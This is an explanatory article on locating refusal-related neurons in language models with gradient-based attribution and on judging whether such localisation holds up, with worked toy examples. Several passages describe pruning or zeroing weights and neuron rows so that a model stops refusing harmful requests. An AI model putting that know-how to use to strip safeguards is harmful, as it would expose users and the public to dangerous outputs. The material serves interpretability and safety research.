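# Locating safety-relevant neurons in language models with gradient-based attribution, and whether the localisation holds up

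## What is a safety-relevant neuron, and what would it mean to locate one?

A safety-relevant neuron is a unit inside a language model whose activity affects how the model behaves where safety is at stake. Researchers most often study refusal, as when a model that answers ordinary requests declines to help with a burglary. To locate the neurons involved, they score every neuron for its contribution to refusing, then change the highest-scoring ones to see whether refusal changes too. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

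If a small fraction of a model's units carried refusal, a developer could monitor them, repair them or protect them from damage. Whether this would work depends largely on what "carried" means and what counts as a unit.

### How an MLP neuron works

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates its reply one token at a time. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each token position has its own long vector of numbers, called the residual stream. The model's layers update this vector one after another. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, for every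 token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of the MLP. Most current models use a gated design, and *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU as the commonest version, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, break a SwiGLU neuron down into three weight vectors: a gate vector, a linear input vector and an output vector. All three stay fixed once training ends. If $x$ is the residual stream at one position, after a rescaling step, the neuron's activation is

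$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

and the neuron adds $a \times w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. Each dot product measures how strongly $x$ points along a weight vector. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so the gate acts roughly as a switch.

If the gate product is 3.0 and the input product is 0.7, Swish turns 3.0 into about 2.86, and the activation is about 2.0. If the gate product were −3.0 instead, the activation would be about −0.1, and the neuron would add almost nothing. If the gate product were 3.0 but the input product were −0.7, the activation would be about −2.0, and the neuron would subtract its output vector. The output vector is fixed, and the activation determines how much of it is added or subtracted. The same neuron can therefore push towards refusal on one prompt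 and away from it on another.

As *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out, an MLP neuron also cannot compare token positions, so it cannot by itself find the harmful word in a request. It can only transform a signal that attention has already brought to its position, so a "safety neuron" is at best one step in a longer computation.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers add refusal after the main training run, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on requests paired with the replies they want, adjusting the weights to make each token of those replies more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) mixes ordinary instructions with toxic prompts whose target reply is a safe refusal.

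Preference training normally follows, using examples that each contain a request, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. For safety, the preferred reply can be a refusal and the rejected one harmful text (*Addition by Subtraction*, 2026). In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the developers sample several of the model's own answers to a harmful prompt and form a pair when the samples include a refusal and an unsafe answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is less direct, because it uses a separate reward model to score replies. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) also train models on written reasoning that justifies the decision to help or refuse.

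Safety examples make up a small part of this training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model family, describes a 7-billion-parameter "thinking" model for which safety prompts account for about 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples used in fine-tuning and about 12,000 of the 200,000 used in preference training.

These training objectives don't refer to individual neurons. The training signal depends on the text of the reply, and training can change any weight that improves it. The model has not necessarily learned to refuse harm as such. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models also pick up harmless cues that happen to accompany harmful requests in the training data, which would explain why they refuse some harmless requests (over-refusal). A neuron that responds to such a cue may contribute to refusal without having much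 to do with danger.

### Turning refusal into a number

Attribution divides a number among the parts of the model that produced it. Refusal is a property of a text, so researchers must first choose a number to represent it, and they need labelled prompts to compute that number.

The labels matter because a model uses many neurons on any prompt for grammar, word meaning and the format of a conversation. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) warn in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that scores from a single prompt would pick out these general-purpose neurons. They therefore compare harmful prompts with matched harmless ones. For example, "How do I break into my neighbour's house?" might be paired with "How do I paint my neighbour's house?" Most of the words are the same, and a neuron that matters equally for both prompts is a poor candidate for a safety neuron.

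The usual number is the refusal margin. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, start from the observation that a chat model tends to commit itself at the first token of its reply. Refusals open with words like "I" or "Sorry", and compliant replies with "Sure" or "Here". The margin is the score of the refusal openings minus the score of the compliance openings at that position. Here are invented scores for the burglary question:

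| First token | Kind of opening | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | refusal | 15.0 |
| "Sorry" | refusal | 12.0 |
| "Sure" | compliance | 10.5 |
| "Here" | compliance | 9.5 |

The refusal tokens average 13.5 and the compliance tokens 10.0, so the margin is +3.5 and the model should refuse. If the margin were negative, the model should answer. Some researchers use the highest score in each group instead of the average, which would give 15.0 − 10.5 = +4.5. Eswar and colleagues give the maximum in their text but the average in their algorithm, so it is unclear which they used.

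The model computes token scores by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed matrix, so the margin corresponds to a fixed direction in that stream. Liu and colleagues obtain this direction by subtracting the average unembedding vector of the compliance tokens from that of the refusal tokens. A neuron's direct contribution to the margin is its activation times the dot product of its output vector and this direction. If the dot product is 0.4, the neuron with activation 2.0 contributes 0.8 of the 3.5 points, ignoring the final rescaling of the stream.

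The margin is only a stand-in for refusal, because "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I'd be glad to". Liu and colleagues therefore check the sign of the margin against the text that the model goes on to write. The margin is harder to use with thinking models, because their first tokens belong to a reasoning trace that precedes the answer. *Position* (2026) audits unstated assumptions in interpretability research, including the assumption that the chosen metric reflects the property of interest.

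Researchers measure the behaviour itself from whole replies. The harmful-compliance rate, often called the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Nguyen and colleagues use a second model to judge replies to harmful prompts, and count over-refusals by searching for set phrases. These measures are closer to what people care about than the margin is, but a verdict on a finished reply switches between "safe" and "unsafe" with nothing in between. Gradient-based attribution needs a measure that changes smoothly with the activations, as the margin does.

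### What a gradient measures

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes by a very small amount and everything else upstream stays the same. If raising the neuron's activation from 2.00 to 2.01 raises the margin from 3.500 to 3.506, the gradient is 0.6 points of margin per unit of activation. The neuron's direct effect accounts for 0.4 of this. The other 0.2 comes from later layers, whose outputs change because their input from the stream has changed.

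Researchers use gradients for speed. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20,000 neurons are about 5.7 per cent of the total in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, an older open model, which implies about 350,000 neurons in all. Testing them one at a time would take about 350,000 runs per prompt. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the model, computes the slopes for all of them in a single backward pass. Researchers then convert the slopes into attribution scores using one of several formulas.

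Ablation, the slower and more direct test, switches a component off by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measures what changes. It can disagree with a gradient because it makes a large change, while a gradient describes the effect of a tiny one. Eswar and colleagues also note that removing components can push a network into states that never arose in training. The damage may then reflect the unusual state more than the component's importance.

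### Three things that papers call a neuron

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) find no consensus on which unit to examine for safety. Some researchers score single weights, others score rows or columns of weight matrices, and others look for whole layers. Chen and colleagues note that "neuron" can refer to one dimension of any activation, and use it to mean a hidden unit of the MLP. Eswar and colleagues use it to mean one row of a weight matrix, which produces a single output dimension, and state that they do not mean an activation unit.

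The plain word *neuron* is best kept for the hidden unit, and *neuron row* for the row. Sometimes the two coincide in effect and sometimes they are far apart, as the formula for the activation shows:

| What someone sets to zero | What the model loses |
|---|---|
| A hidden unit's activation | Everything that one neuron adds to the residual stream |
| A row of the MLP's gate or linear input matrix | The same thing, since one factor of the activation becomes zero |
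| A row of the MLP's output matrix | One coordinate of what all the layer's neurons add together |
| A row of an attention matrix | One coordinate inside the attention block, and no MLP neuron |
| A single weight | A small part of one row |

The terms "row" and "column" are unreliable across papers. Liu and colleagues write a neuron's output vector as a column of the output matrix, while Chen and colleagues write it as a row, because the two papers lay out the matrix differently.

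Percentages of weights and percentages of neurons are not directly comparable. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each MLP neuron has three vectors of 4,096 weights, so a set can include a weight from every neuron and still contain fewer than one in ten thousand of the MLP weights.

### Five claims about a located set

"We found the refusal neurons" can mean any of five things, which call for different tests and permit different uses.

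| Claim | What a test must show | What it would entitle a researcher to do |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The activations distinguish refusal from compliance on new prompts | Monitor the neurons |
| Sufficient | Changing the set produces the effect | Edit the set to obtain that effect |
| Necessary | The behaviour fails without the set | Protect the set, and check it after every update |
| Specific | Random sets do not reproduce the effect | Credit the effect to these neurons and not to any disturbance of that size |
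| Unique | No other set does the same job | Call the set *the* mechanism, and inspect it alone |

A predictive claim is the easiest to support because it requires only a lasting correlation, not a causal explanation. Chen and colleagues, for example, feed neuron activations to a simple classifier that estimates, before the model writes anything, whether the reply will be harmful. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate the limit of such claims. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer could be driving both the activations and the refusal.

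Testing whether neurons are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour requires intervention. Liu and colleagues test necessity by ablation and sufficiency by patching. To patch, they run a harmless prompt, replace the chosen neurons' activations with the values from a harmful prompt, and see whether the model refuses. A claim of sufficiency needs to specify the change and the effect, because one experiment can support both kinds of claim. If switching off a set of neurons ends refusal, the set was necessary for refusal on those prompts, and switching it off was sufficient to end refusal. Eswar and colleagues instead zero rows to produce refusal, so they look for rows that favour compliance.

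A set can also be sufficient without being necessary. For example, a model's margin on some prompt might be −3 with two separate groups of neurons switched off, and each group might add 4. With both groups on, the margin is +5 and the model refuses. With only one on, the margin is +1 and the model still refuses. Each group is therefore sufficient, but neither is necessary or unique. A researcher who found only one group could help protect refusal by freezing it during later training, but would be badly misled if they inspected only that group to judge whether the model could still refuse.

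Specificity matters because any large enough disturbance may change a model's behaviour, and some layers are more sensitive than others. A scoring method might therefore identify only the right layers, not the right components within them. To check for this, Chen and colleagues and Eswar and colleagues both use a layer-matched random control, a comparison set with the same number of components in each layer, chosen at random. Specificity does not rule out side effects. Li and colleagues separately require "locality", meaning that changing the located region leaves the model's other abilities intact, which anyone who plans to edit a model will also need.

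The evidence a study needs depends on its purpose. Eswar and colleagues hold that safety editing requires only sufficiency and specificity, and they make no claim of necessity or uniqueness. They add that presenting the top-ranked rows as the mechanism would require showing necessity as well. That seems right for editing, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a patch can reproduce an output through components that are dormant in normal use. Such an edit may work well and still reveal little about how the unedited model refuses.

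Uniqueness is the hardest claim to establish because it concerns every set of neurons that nobody has tried. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which studies whether interpretability methods can single out one explanation, raises the possibility of dropping uniqueness and requiring only that an explanation predict behaviour or allow control over it. That standard could be enough for a monitor or an edit, but not for a guarantee that refusal will survive as long as one set of neurons stays intact, because later training might override that set through changes elsewhere in the network.

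## How does a gradient become a score for each neuron?

Researchers need a set of neurons to test any of the five claims, and they usually get one by ranking every neuron and taking the top of the list. To rank by gradient, they convert each neuron's gradient into an estimate of how far the refusal margin would move if the neuron's activation changed. The formulas differ mainly in which activation change they estimate the effect of and where they measure the gradient.

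### From a slope to a score

Let $m$ be the margin, $a$ a neuron's activation on some prompt, and $a'$ another value that the activation might take. Moving the neuron from $a$ to $a'$ changes the margin by roughly the size of the move times the slope:

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it treats the margin as a straight line with the slope found at $a$.

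For ablation to zero, $a'$ is 0 and the estimated change is $-a\,\partial m/\partial a$. Researchers drop the minus sign, so that a neuron supporting refusal gets a positive score, and call the result gradient × activation:

$$s = a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Suppose a toy model has two neurons and its margin is $m = 3h_1 - 2h_2$. If a prompt gives $h_1 = 1.2$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, the margin is 2.6.

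| Neuron | Activation | Slope | Score | Margin after ablation | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1.2 | 3 | 3.6 | −1.0 | −3.6 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | 3.6 | +1.0 |

Apart from the dropped minus sign, the scores equal the true effects of ablation, because $m$ is linear and so has constant slopes. Ablating the first neuron makes the margin negative, so the model should comply. The second neuron makes refusal less likely. Real language models are not linear, so the estimate can be badly wrong for them.

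In attribution patching, $a'$ is the neuron's activation on another prompt. If $h_1$ is 0.2 when the user asks how to paint the neighbour's house, then setting it to 0.2 on the burglary prompt should change the margin by $(0.2 - 1.2) \times 3 = -3.0$. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) defines the exact quantity being estimated as the average effect of patching one component over many pairs of prompts. Papers differ on the sign because some subtract the original activation from the replacement and others do the reverse.

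The same reasoning yields a score for a single weight. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, wanted to remove most of a network's connections before training it. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) sets out the derivation. Multiply each weight $w$ by a mask $c$, which is 1 in the intact network and 0 once the weight is gone. If $L$ is the loss (the error that training reduces), its slope with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ is $w\,\partial L/\partial w$. The SNIP score is the size of that slope:

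$$\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\right|$$

Weight scores and neuron scores are closely related. If the margin $m$ replaces the loss, the signed sum of $w\,\partial m/\partial w$ over the weights in a neuron's output vector is exactly that neuron's gradient × activation, summed over token positions. For a neuron row, the signed sum is the row's output times the gradient of the margin with respect to that output, ignoring any bias term. Summing absolute values usually gives a larger total, because contributions with opposite signs no longer cancel.

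### Averaging the slope along a path

Suppose that the margin depends on one neuron as $m = a^2$, and that $a = 2$. Ablating the neuron lowers the margin by 4. The slope at $a = 2$ is 4, so gradient × activation gives 8, twice the true effect. Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with its average along a path from a baseline $a'$ to the actual value:

$$\text{IG} = (a - a')\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a' + \alpha(a - a')} d\alpha$$

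Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activation. In the example, the slope rises steadily from 0 to 4 and averages 2, and 2 × 2 gives the correct answer of 4. In practice, a computer approximates this with a limited number of steps. Ten even steps, with the slope measured at the end of each, give 4.4, and sixteen give 4.25.

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) was an early use of this score on language models. It looked for MLP neurons, in the sense used here, that help a model fill in a missing fact, and it used the probability of the correct answer as the output. The method gradually raised a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value, accumulated the gradients, and kept the neurons whose score exceeded a threshold.

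If only one neuron's activation changes, the integral is $m(a) - m(a')$, which a researcher could find with a single ablation. Changing many neurons together saves compute because each backward pass then gives a slope for all of them. The resulting scores divide the effect of the joint change among the neurons, and a neuron's score need not match the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

Conductance, from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, moves the input instead. The path begins at an uninformative input, such as a text whose token vectors are all zero, and ends at the real one. The neuron's activation changes along the way, and conductance adds up the slope times each change:

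$$\text{Cond} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{i}(a_i - a_{i-1})$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues' implementation scaled poorly, so they limited one test to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) then proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that total conductance equals integrated gradients computed on a hidden layer along this path, a quantity that standard gradient tools can compute.

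Conductance satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores in a hidden layer add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline. This holds when all the information from the input passes through that layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around each MLP, so the neurons of one MLP account for only part of that difference.

It isn't clear which of these scores is best, even from their inventors' own tests. Dhamdhere and colleagues scored filters (groups of related neurons) in an image classifier and compared each score with the effect of removing one filter. Gradient × activation had a correlation of 0.92 with that effect, against 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for the plain activation. They warn that this test favours gradient × activation, because removing filters one at a time is almost the same as taking a gradient. When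 they instead trained small classifiers on the five top-scoring filters, conductance did better, with 69 per cent accuracy against 57.

The name "integrated gradients" now covers several procedures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conductance from two variants. One moves the input but averages the slopes before multiplying by the total change in activation, and the other moves the internal activations directly. The path also doesn't have to be straight. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own gradients to choose each step, to avoid stretches where the slope is nearly zero.

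### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, begins with the value of the margin at the output and divides it among the units that produced it, then among the units that produced those, and so on back through the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes it as a backward decomposition that conserves the total at every layer. For a linear step in which unit $j$ has the value $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i$, the basic rule gives each input a share in proportion to its contribution:

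$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

$R$ stands for relevance, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the two-neuron model, the output has a relevance of 2.6. The first neuron contributed 3.6 and the second −1.0, so these are their relevances. They equal the neurons' gradient × activation scores. Suppose $h_1 = 2u + v$, with $u = 0.5$ and $v = 0.2$. The first neuron's 3.6 then splits into 3.0 for $u$ and 0.6 for $v$, and with the second neuron's −1.0 the total is still 2.6.

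LRP departs from the ordinary gradient at the nonlinear steps, where each operation has its own rule. The usual ones for a transformer are:

| Operation | Rule on the way back |
|---|---|
| Rescaling of the residual stream | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Swish | Pass all the relevance to the input |
| Gate multiplied by linear input | Give half to each |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants, or give them a share |

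The half rule corrects the same double counting seen with $m = a^2$. Both factors of a gated neuron depend on the residual stream, so multiplying the stream by the slope counts their product twice. Arora and colleagues prove this for a gated MLP with the Swish factor held constant. Without the correction, an early neuron's score would double each time its influence passed through a later MLP.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early transformer versions of LRP applied these rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the MLPs' activation functions. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) covers both. It also assigns some relevance to the attention weights and passes it back through the softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to one. Because the softmax has a nonzero output even when its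 inputs are zero, the rule lets a constant term absorb some of the relevance, so the inputs' shares don't always add up to the total.

Every hidden unit gets a relevance score as a by-product of one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores in Phi-1.5, a small open model, to find one MLP neuron associated with cold and another with sweets. When they switched off the first and strongly amplified the second, the model wrote that ice bears live in a candy store. This shows that the scores can identify neurons that visibly affect the output, but the demonstration used one prompt and a forceful intervention.

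A unit's relevance can also be written as $R = a\rho$, its activation times a propagation coefficient $\rho$ that replaces the slope. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this coefficient in attribution patching, which gives the estimate $(a' - a)\rho$. They compared both estimates with exact patching on sentences where the model must work out who received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, an older model, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 using the ordinary slope and 0.956 using the coefficient. These figures are for the summed output of each MLP, not for single neurons.

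### Signs, baselines and averages

After choosing a formula, a researcher still has several decisions to make that can each reorder the ranking, including whether to keep the sign of each score. In the two-neuron model, a ranking by absolute value would list $h_2$ as a refusal neuron of modest importance, although it works against refusal. Absolute values suit pruning, where any change is unwelcome. When editing a behaviour, a researcher can use the sign to judge whether changing a neuron is likely to strengthen or weaken that behaviour. Activation alone isn't enough to determine the sign, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out, because an active neuron may push the output either way.

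Positive and negative scores can also cancel, so a neuron that scores +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half averages zero and does not stand out in a signed ranking. Eswar and colleagues avoid this by separating the signs before averaging. They are looking for rows that favour compliance, so they set positive scores to zero and average the absolute values over all prompts, which gives 1.0 in this example.

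The baseline matters as much. Zhang and colleagues list the zero vector, a vector of ones and samples from the training data among the common choices. If $h_1$ averages 1.1 on ordinary text, its score in the toy model could be any of these:

| Baseline for $h_1 = 1.2$ | Score |
|---|---|
| Zero | 3 × (1.2 − 0) = 3.6 |
| Its value on the harmless prompt, 0.2 | 3 × (1.2 − 0.2) = 3.0 |
| Its average on ordinary text, 1.1 | 3 × (1.2 − 1.1) = 0.3 |

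With a zero baseline, a neuron that is always strongly active can rank high on every prompt. Arora and colleagues ran into this problem and removed 12 such neurons by hand because they appeared in every circuit and seemed to carry nothing specific to the task. The average baseline would give such neurons low scores automatically, but it would also hide a constant contribution that the behaviour might need.

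The margin is computed at the last token position of the prompt, but a neuron has an activation at every position, and attention can carry its influence forward from any of them. Adding the neuron's scores over all positions estimates the effect of ablating it throughout the prompt. Arora and colleagues treat one neuron at two positions as two units when they trace a computation, and add their scores when they need one score per prompt. Taking the mean instead would make prompts of different lengths hard to compare, because a neuron that responds to one word would score lower in a longer prompt.

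Averaging over prompts has a similar drawback. A neuron that scores 5 on one prompt in fifty and zero on the rest averages 0.1, so it ranks below a neuron that scores 0.2 on all of them. If the model uses different neurons to detect different kinds of harm, averaging over a mixed set of prompts will favour neurons that respond to what those kinds have in common.

### Why not ablate every neuron?

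Using gradients greatly reduces the number of passes needed to score every neuron. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, has 442,368 MLP neurons (36 layers of 12,288). For their refusal experiments, Eswar and colleagues compute scores on 64 matched pairs, or 128 prompts. Ablating each MLP neuron separately on all 128 prompts would take about 57 million forward passes, while gradient × activation needs 128 forward and 128 backward passes.

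| Method | Formula | Passes for each prompt or pair |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation | $m(a) - m(0)$ | One forward pass per neuron, plus one |
| Gradient × activation | $a\,\partial m/\partial a$ | One forward, one backward |
| Attribution patching | $(a' - a)\,\partial m/\partial a$ | Two forward, one backward |
| Integrated gradients, $n$ steps | $(a - a')$ × average slope | About $n$ forward, $n$ backward |
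| Relevance propagation | $a\rho$ | One forward, one backward |

Integrated gradients with the 16 steps that Eswar and colleagues use would therefore take about 2,048 forward passes and 2,048 backward passes. They score neuron rows, which outnumber neurons. They list 1,245,184 rows for Qwen3-8B, but they count 32 blocks and the model has 36. At 38,912 rows per block, the correct total is about 1.4 million.

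An exhaustive search is possible on a single prompt. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* records the model's replies to "Who are you?" when each MLP neuron was pushed up and then down. Including retries, this took 1,891,603 replies. Doing the same for 128 prompts would take about 242 million.

Gradients are therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist of neurons to ablate. Ablating 200 neurons one at a time on 128 prompts takes 25,600 forward passes, which is manageable. Ablation can then show which of these neurons the gradient scored too highly, but it can't identify important neurons that the gradient left off the list.

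### A current pipeline

Arora and colleagues built most of these pieces into a procedure for tracing circuits, the parts of a model's computation that produce a given behaviour. They developed it on Llama 3.1 8B and scored MLP neurons in the strict sense. Scoring the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs instead gave circuits about a hundred times larger. A run goes as follows:

1. Choose the number to explain. In their main benchmark, which tests subject–verb agreement, it is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one, such as "are" minus "is" after "The parents". This has the same form as a refusal margin.
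2. Run the model normally and store the activations.
3. Run one backward pass through a simplified version of the model, in which the rescaling divisors, the Swish factors and the attention weights are constants, with the half rule at each gate.
4. Multiply each neuron's activation by the resulting slope. If every prompt has a counterpart, use the difference between the two activations.
5. Keep the neurons with the highest scores. For single prompts, the threshold is 0.5 per cent of the number being explained.
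6. Score the connections between the remaining neurons in the same way, with one neuron's activation as the output and an earlier neuron's as the input. Blocking the gradient through the MLPs in between isolates the direct connection.
7. Test the selected neurons on the original, unsimplified model.

The last step matters because the simplified model is used only to compute scores. To test whether the circuit was sufficient, Arora and colleagues set every neuron outside it to its average activation and checked that the behaviour survived. To test whether it was necessary, they did the same to the neurons inside it and checked that the behaviour disappeared. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and evaluated the circuits on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The behaviour was subject–verb agreement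 in template sentences, which is much narrower than refusal, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many neurons refusal would need.

This backward pass also gave better circuits than integrated gradients in almost every setting, even though integrated gradients used ten backward passes. Its advantage over the plain gradient is less clear for larger components. On a public benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLPs, the new method and ordinary attribution patching had the same average error, 0.08.

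Arora and colleagues examined one prompt more closely, asking the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The threshold left 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Selecting neurons by description makes the circuit easier to read than the full list of 257. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

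## How is a general importance score made specific to safety?

A language model has to process a harmful request before it can refuse it, so a neuron can score highly on harmful prompts without having anything to do with safety. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a request for five steps to commit fraud. The model must identify that the user wants a list of steps, identify fraud as illegal, and compose a refusal.

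Wei and colleagues scored individual weights, which they call neurons, in the older Llama 2 chat models. When they removed the weights that scored highest on refusals, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six standard tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. A model this damaged may fail to refuse simply because it can no longer write a proper sentence.

### Subtracting one list from another

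Wei and colleagues' remedy was to score every weight twice. Their safety data consisted of 420 harmful instructions with refusals that Llama 2 itself had written. Their utility data consisted of ordinary instructions and answers, from which they had filtered out anything related to safety. On each dataset they computed the SNIP score, using the negative log-probability of the reply as the loss. They then ranked the weights within each matrix row, and kept those in the top $q$ per cent for safety that were not in the top $p$ per cent for utility:

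$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) - S^{\text{utility}}(p)$$

The minus sign means that any weight in the utility set is removed from the safety set. Suppose a row has ten weights and both percentages are 30. If weights 2, 5 and 7 score highest for safety, and weights 2, 7 and 9 score highest for utility, only weight 5 remains.

The rule is simple, but it ignores how narrowly a weight misses a cut-off. If weight 5 came fourth for utility, it would still count as a pure safety weight. The result therefore depends on the two cut-offs, and Wei and colleagues tried a grid of values for them. SNIP also ignores sign, so weights that work against refusal can enter the list. The subtraction also removes from the list every weight that refusal shares with ordinary language use. The remaining set may be fairly specific to safety but contain only a small part of what the model needs to refuse.

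*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to MLP neurons in the strict sense. It combines gradient × activation over the token positions of the reply, then averages the result over 802 jailbreak queries (requests worded to get round a model's safeguards) paired with safe refusals. It does the same for 1,000 ordinary queries and answers. Within each layer, it keeps the neurons that are in the top $k$ for jailbreak queries but not in the top $k$ for ordinary ones. It repeats the search in ten languages.

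The harmful and ordinary prompts in these datasets are not matched, so they differ in subject and wording as well as harmfulness, and the replies differ too. A neuron that responds to the typical phrasing of a jailbreak, or that helps to write apologies, could still score highly after the subtraction.

### Subtracting ranks on matched prompts

Eswar and colleagues reduce this problem by using matched pairs, like the two questions about the neighbour's house. They also replace the all-or-nothing cut-off with a continuous score. The procedure searches the attention and MLP matrices for neuron rows that support compliance:

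1. For every prompt, compute the refusal margin and attribute it to the rows, using relevance propagation or integrated gradients.
2. Keep the negative part of each row's score, which measures support for compliance. Average it over the harmful prompts and, separately, over the harmless ones.
3. Within each layer, convert both averages to percentile ranks between 0 and 1.
4. Subtract the harmless rank from the harmful rank.
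5. Rank the rows by their importance for predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, multiply this rank by a penalty weight $\lambda$, and subtract the result.
6. Select the rows with the highest totals.

In symbols, the score of row $i$ is

$$S_i = r_i^{\text{harmful}} - r_i^{\text{harmless}} - \lambda\, r_i^{\text{language}}$$

Here are three invented rows with a penalty weight of 0.5:

| Row | Harmful rank | Harmless rank | Language rank | Score |
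|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.02 − 0.45 = −0.43 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.70 − 0.475 = 0.225 |

Row A would rank first on harmful prompts alone, but it ranks last because it matters almost as much on harmless prompts and is also important for ordinary text. Row C has a larger contrast than row B and would rank above it if the penalty weight $\lambda$ were zero. But zeroing row C would probably harm the model's language, so row B ranks higher for any $\lambda$ above about 0.15.

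Eswar and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.2 to 0.8 and several set sizes. They kept the combination that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts, within limits on over-refusal and loss of fluency. Their final choice of rows therefore depends on behavioural tests as well as attribution.

In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful and harmless ranks differed by more than 0.5 for only 1.9 to 8.5 per cent of rows, depending on the attribution method and the kind of harm. If the two rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 25 per cent. Most rows that are important on a harmful prompt are evidently also important on its harmless twin, so the subtraction matters.

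Ranking within layers makes the scores comparable across depths, where gradients can differ greatly in size, but it discards those sizes. In a layer where every score is tiny, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0003 might move a row from rank 0.2 to rank 0.8, giving it the same contrast as a large change elsewhere. Both sets of ranks also average about 0.5 in every layer, so the average contrast is always about zero and can't show that one layer matters more than another. The contrast can still pick out rows within a layer.

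On Llama 3.1 8B, 77.6 per cent of the top 1 per cent of rows under relevance propagation are in the MLP's gate and linear input matrices, where each row corresponds to an MLP neuron. These matrices hold two-thirds of all the rows that Eswar and colleagues scored, so the concentration of refusal in the MLPs that they describe is mild.

### Scoring a whole reply

The refusal margin depends only on the first token of the reply. Chen and colleagues object that safety training shapes open-ended text, which a fixed set of target tokens cannot represent. One alternative is to attribute the log-probability of a complete refusal, as Wei and colleagues do with SNIP.

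This log-probability is a sum over the tokens of the reply, and so is its gradient. If a refusal has 60 tokens and 5 of them express the decision, the other 55 mostly measure the model's ability to continue a polite English paragraph. A whole-reply score is therefore likely to pick up more neurons for general language than the margin does, and to depend more on what the researcher subtracts afterwards. Wei and colleagues also prepared a short version of their safety data that keeps only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry", which brings the target close to the refusal margin again.

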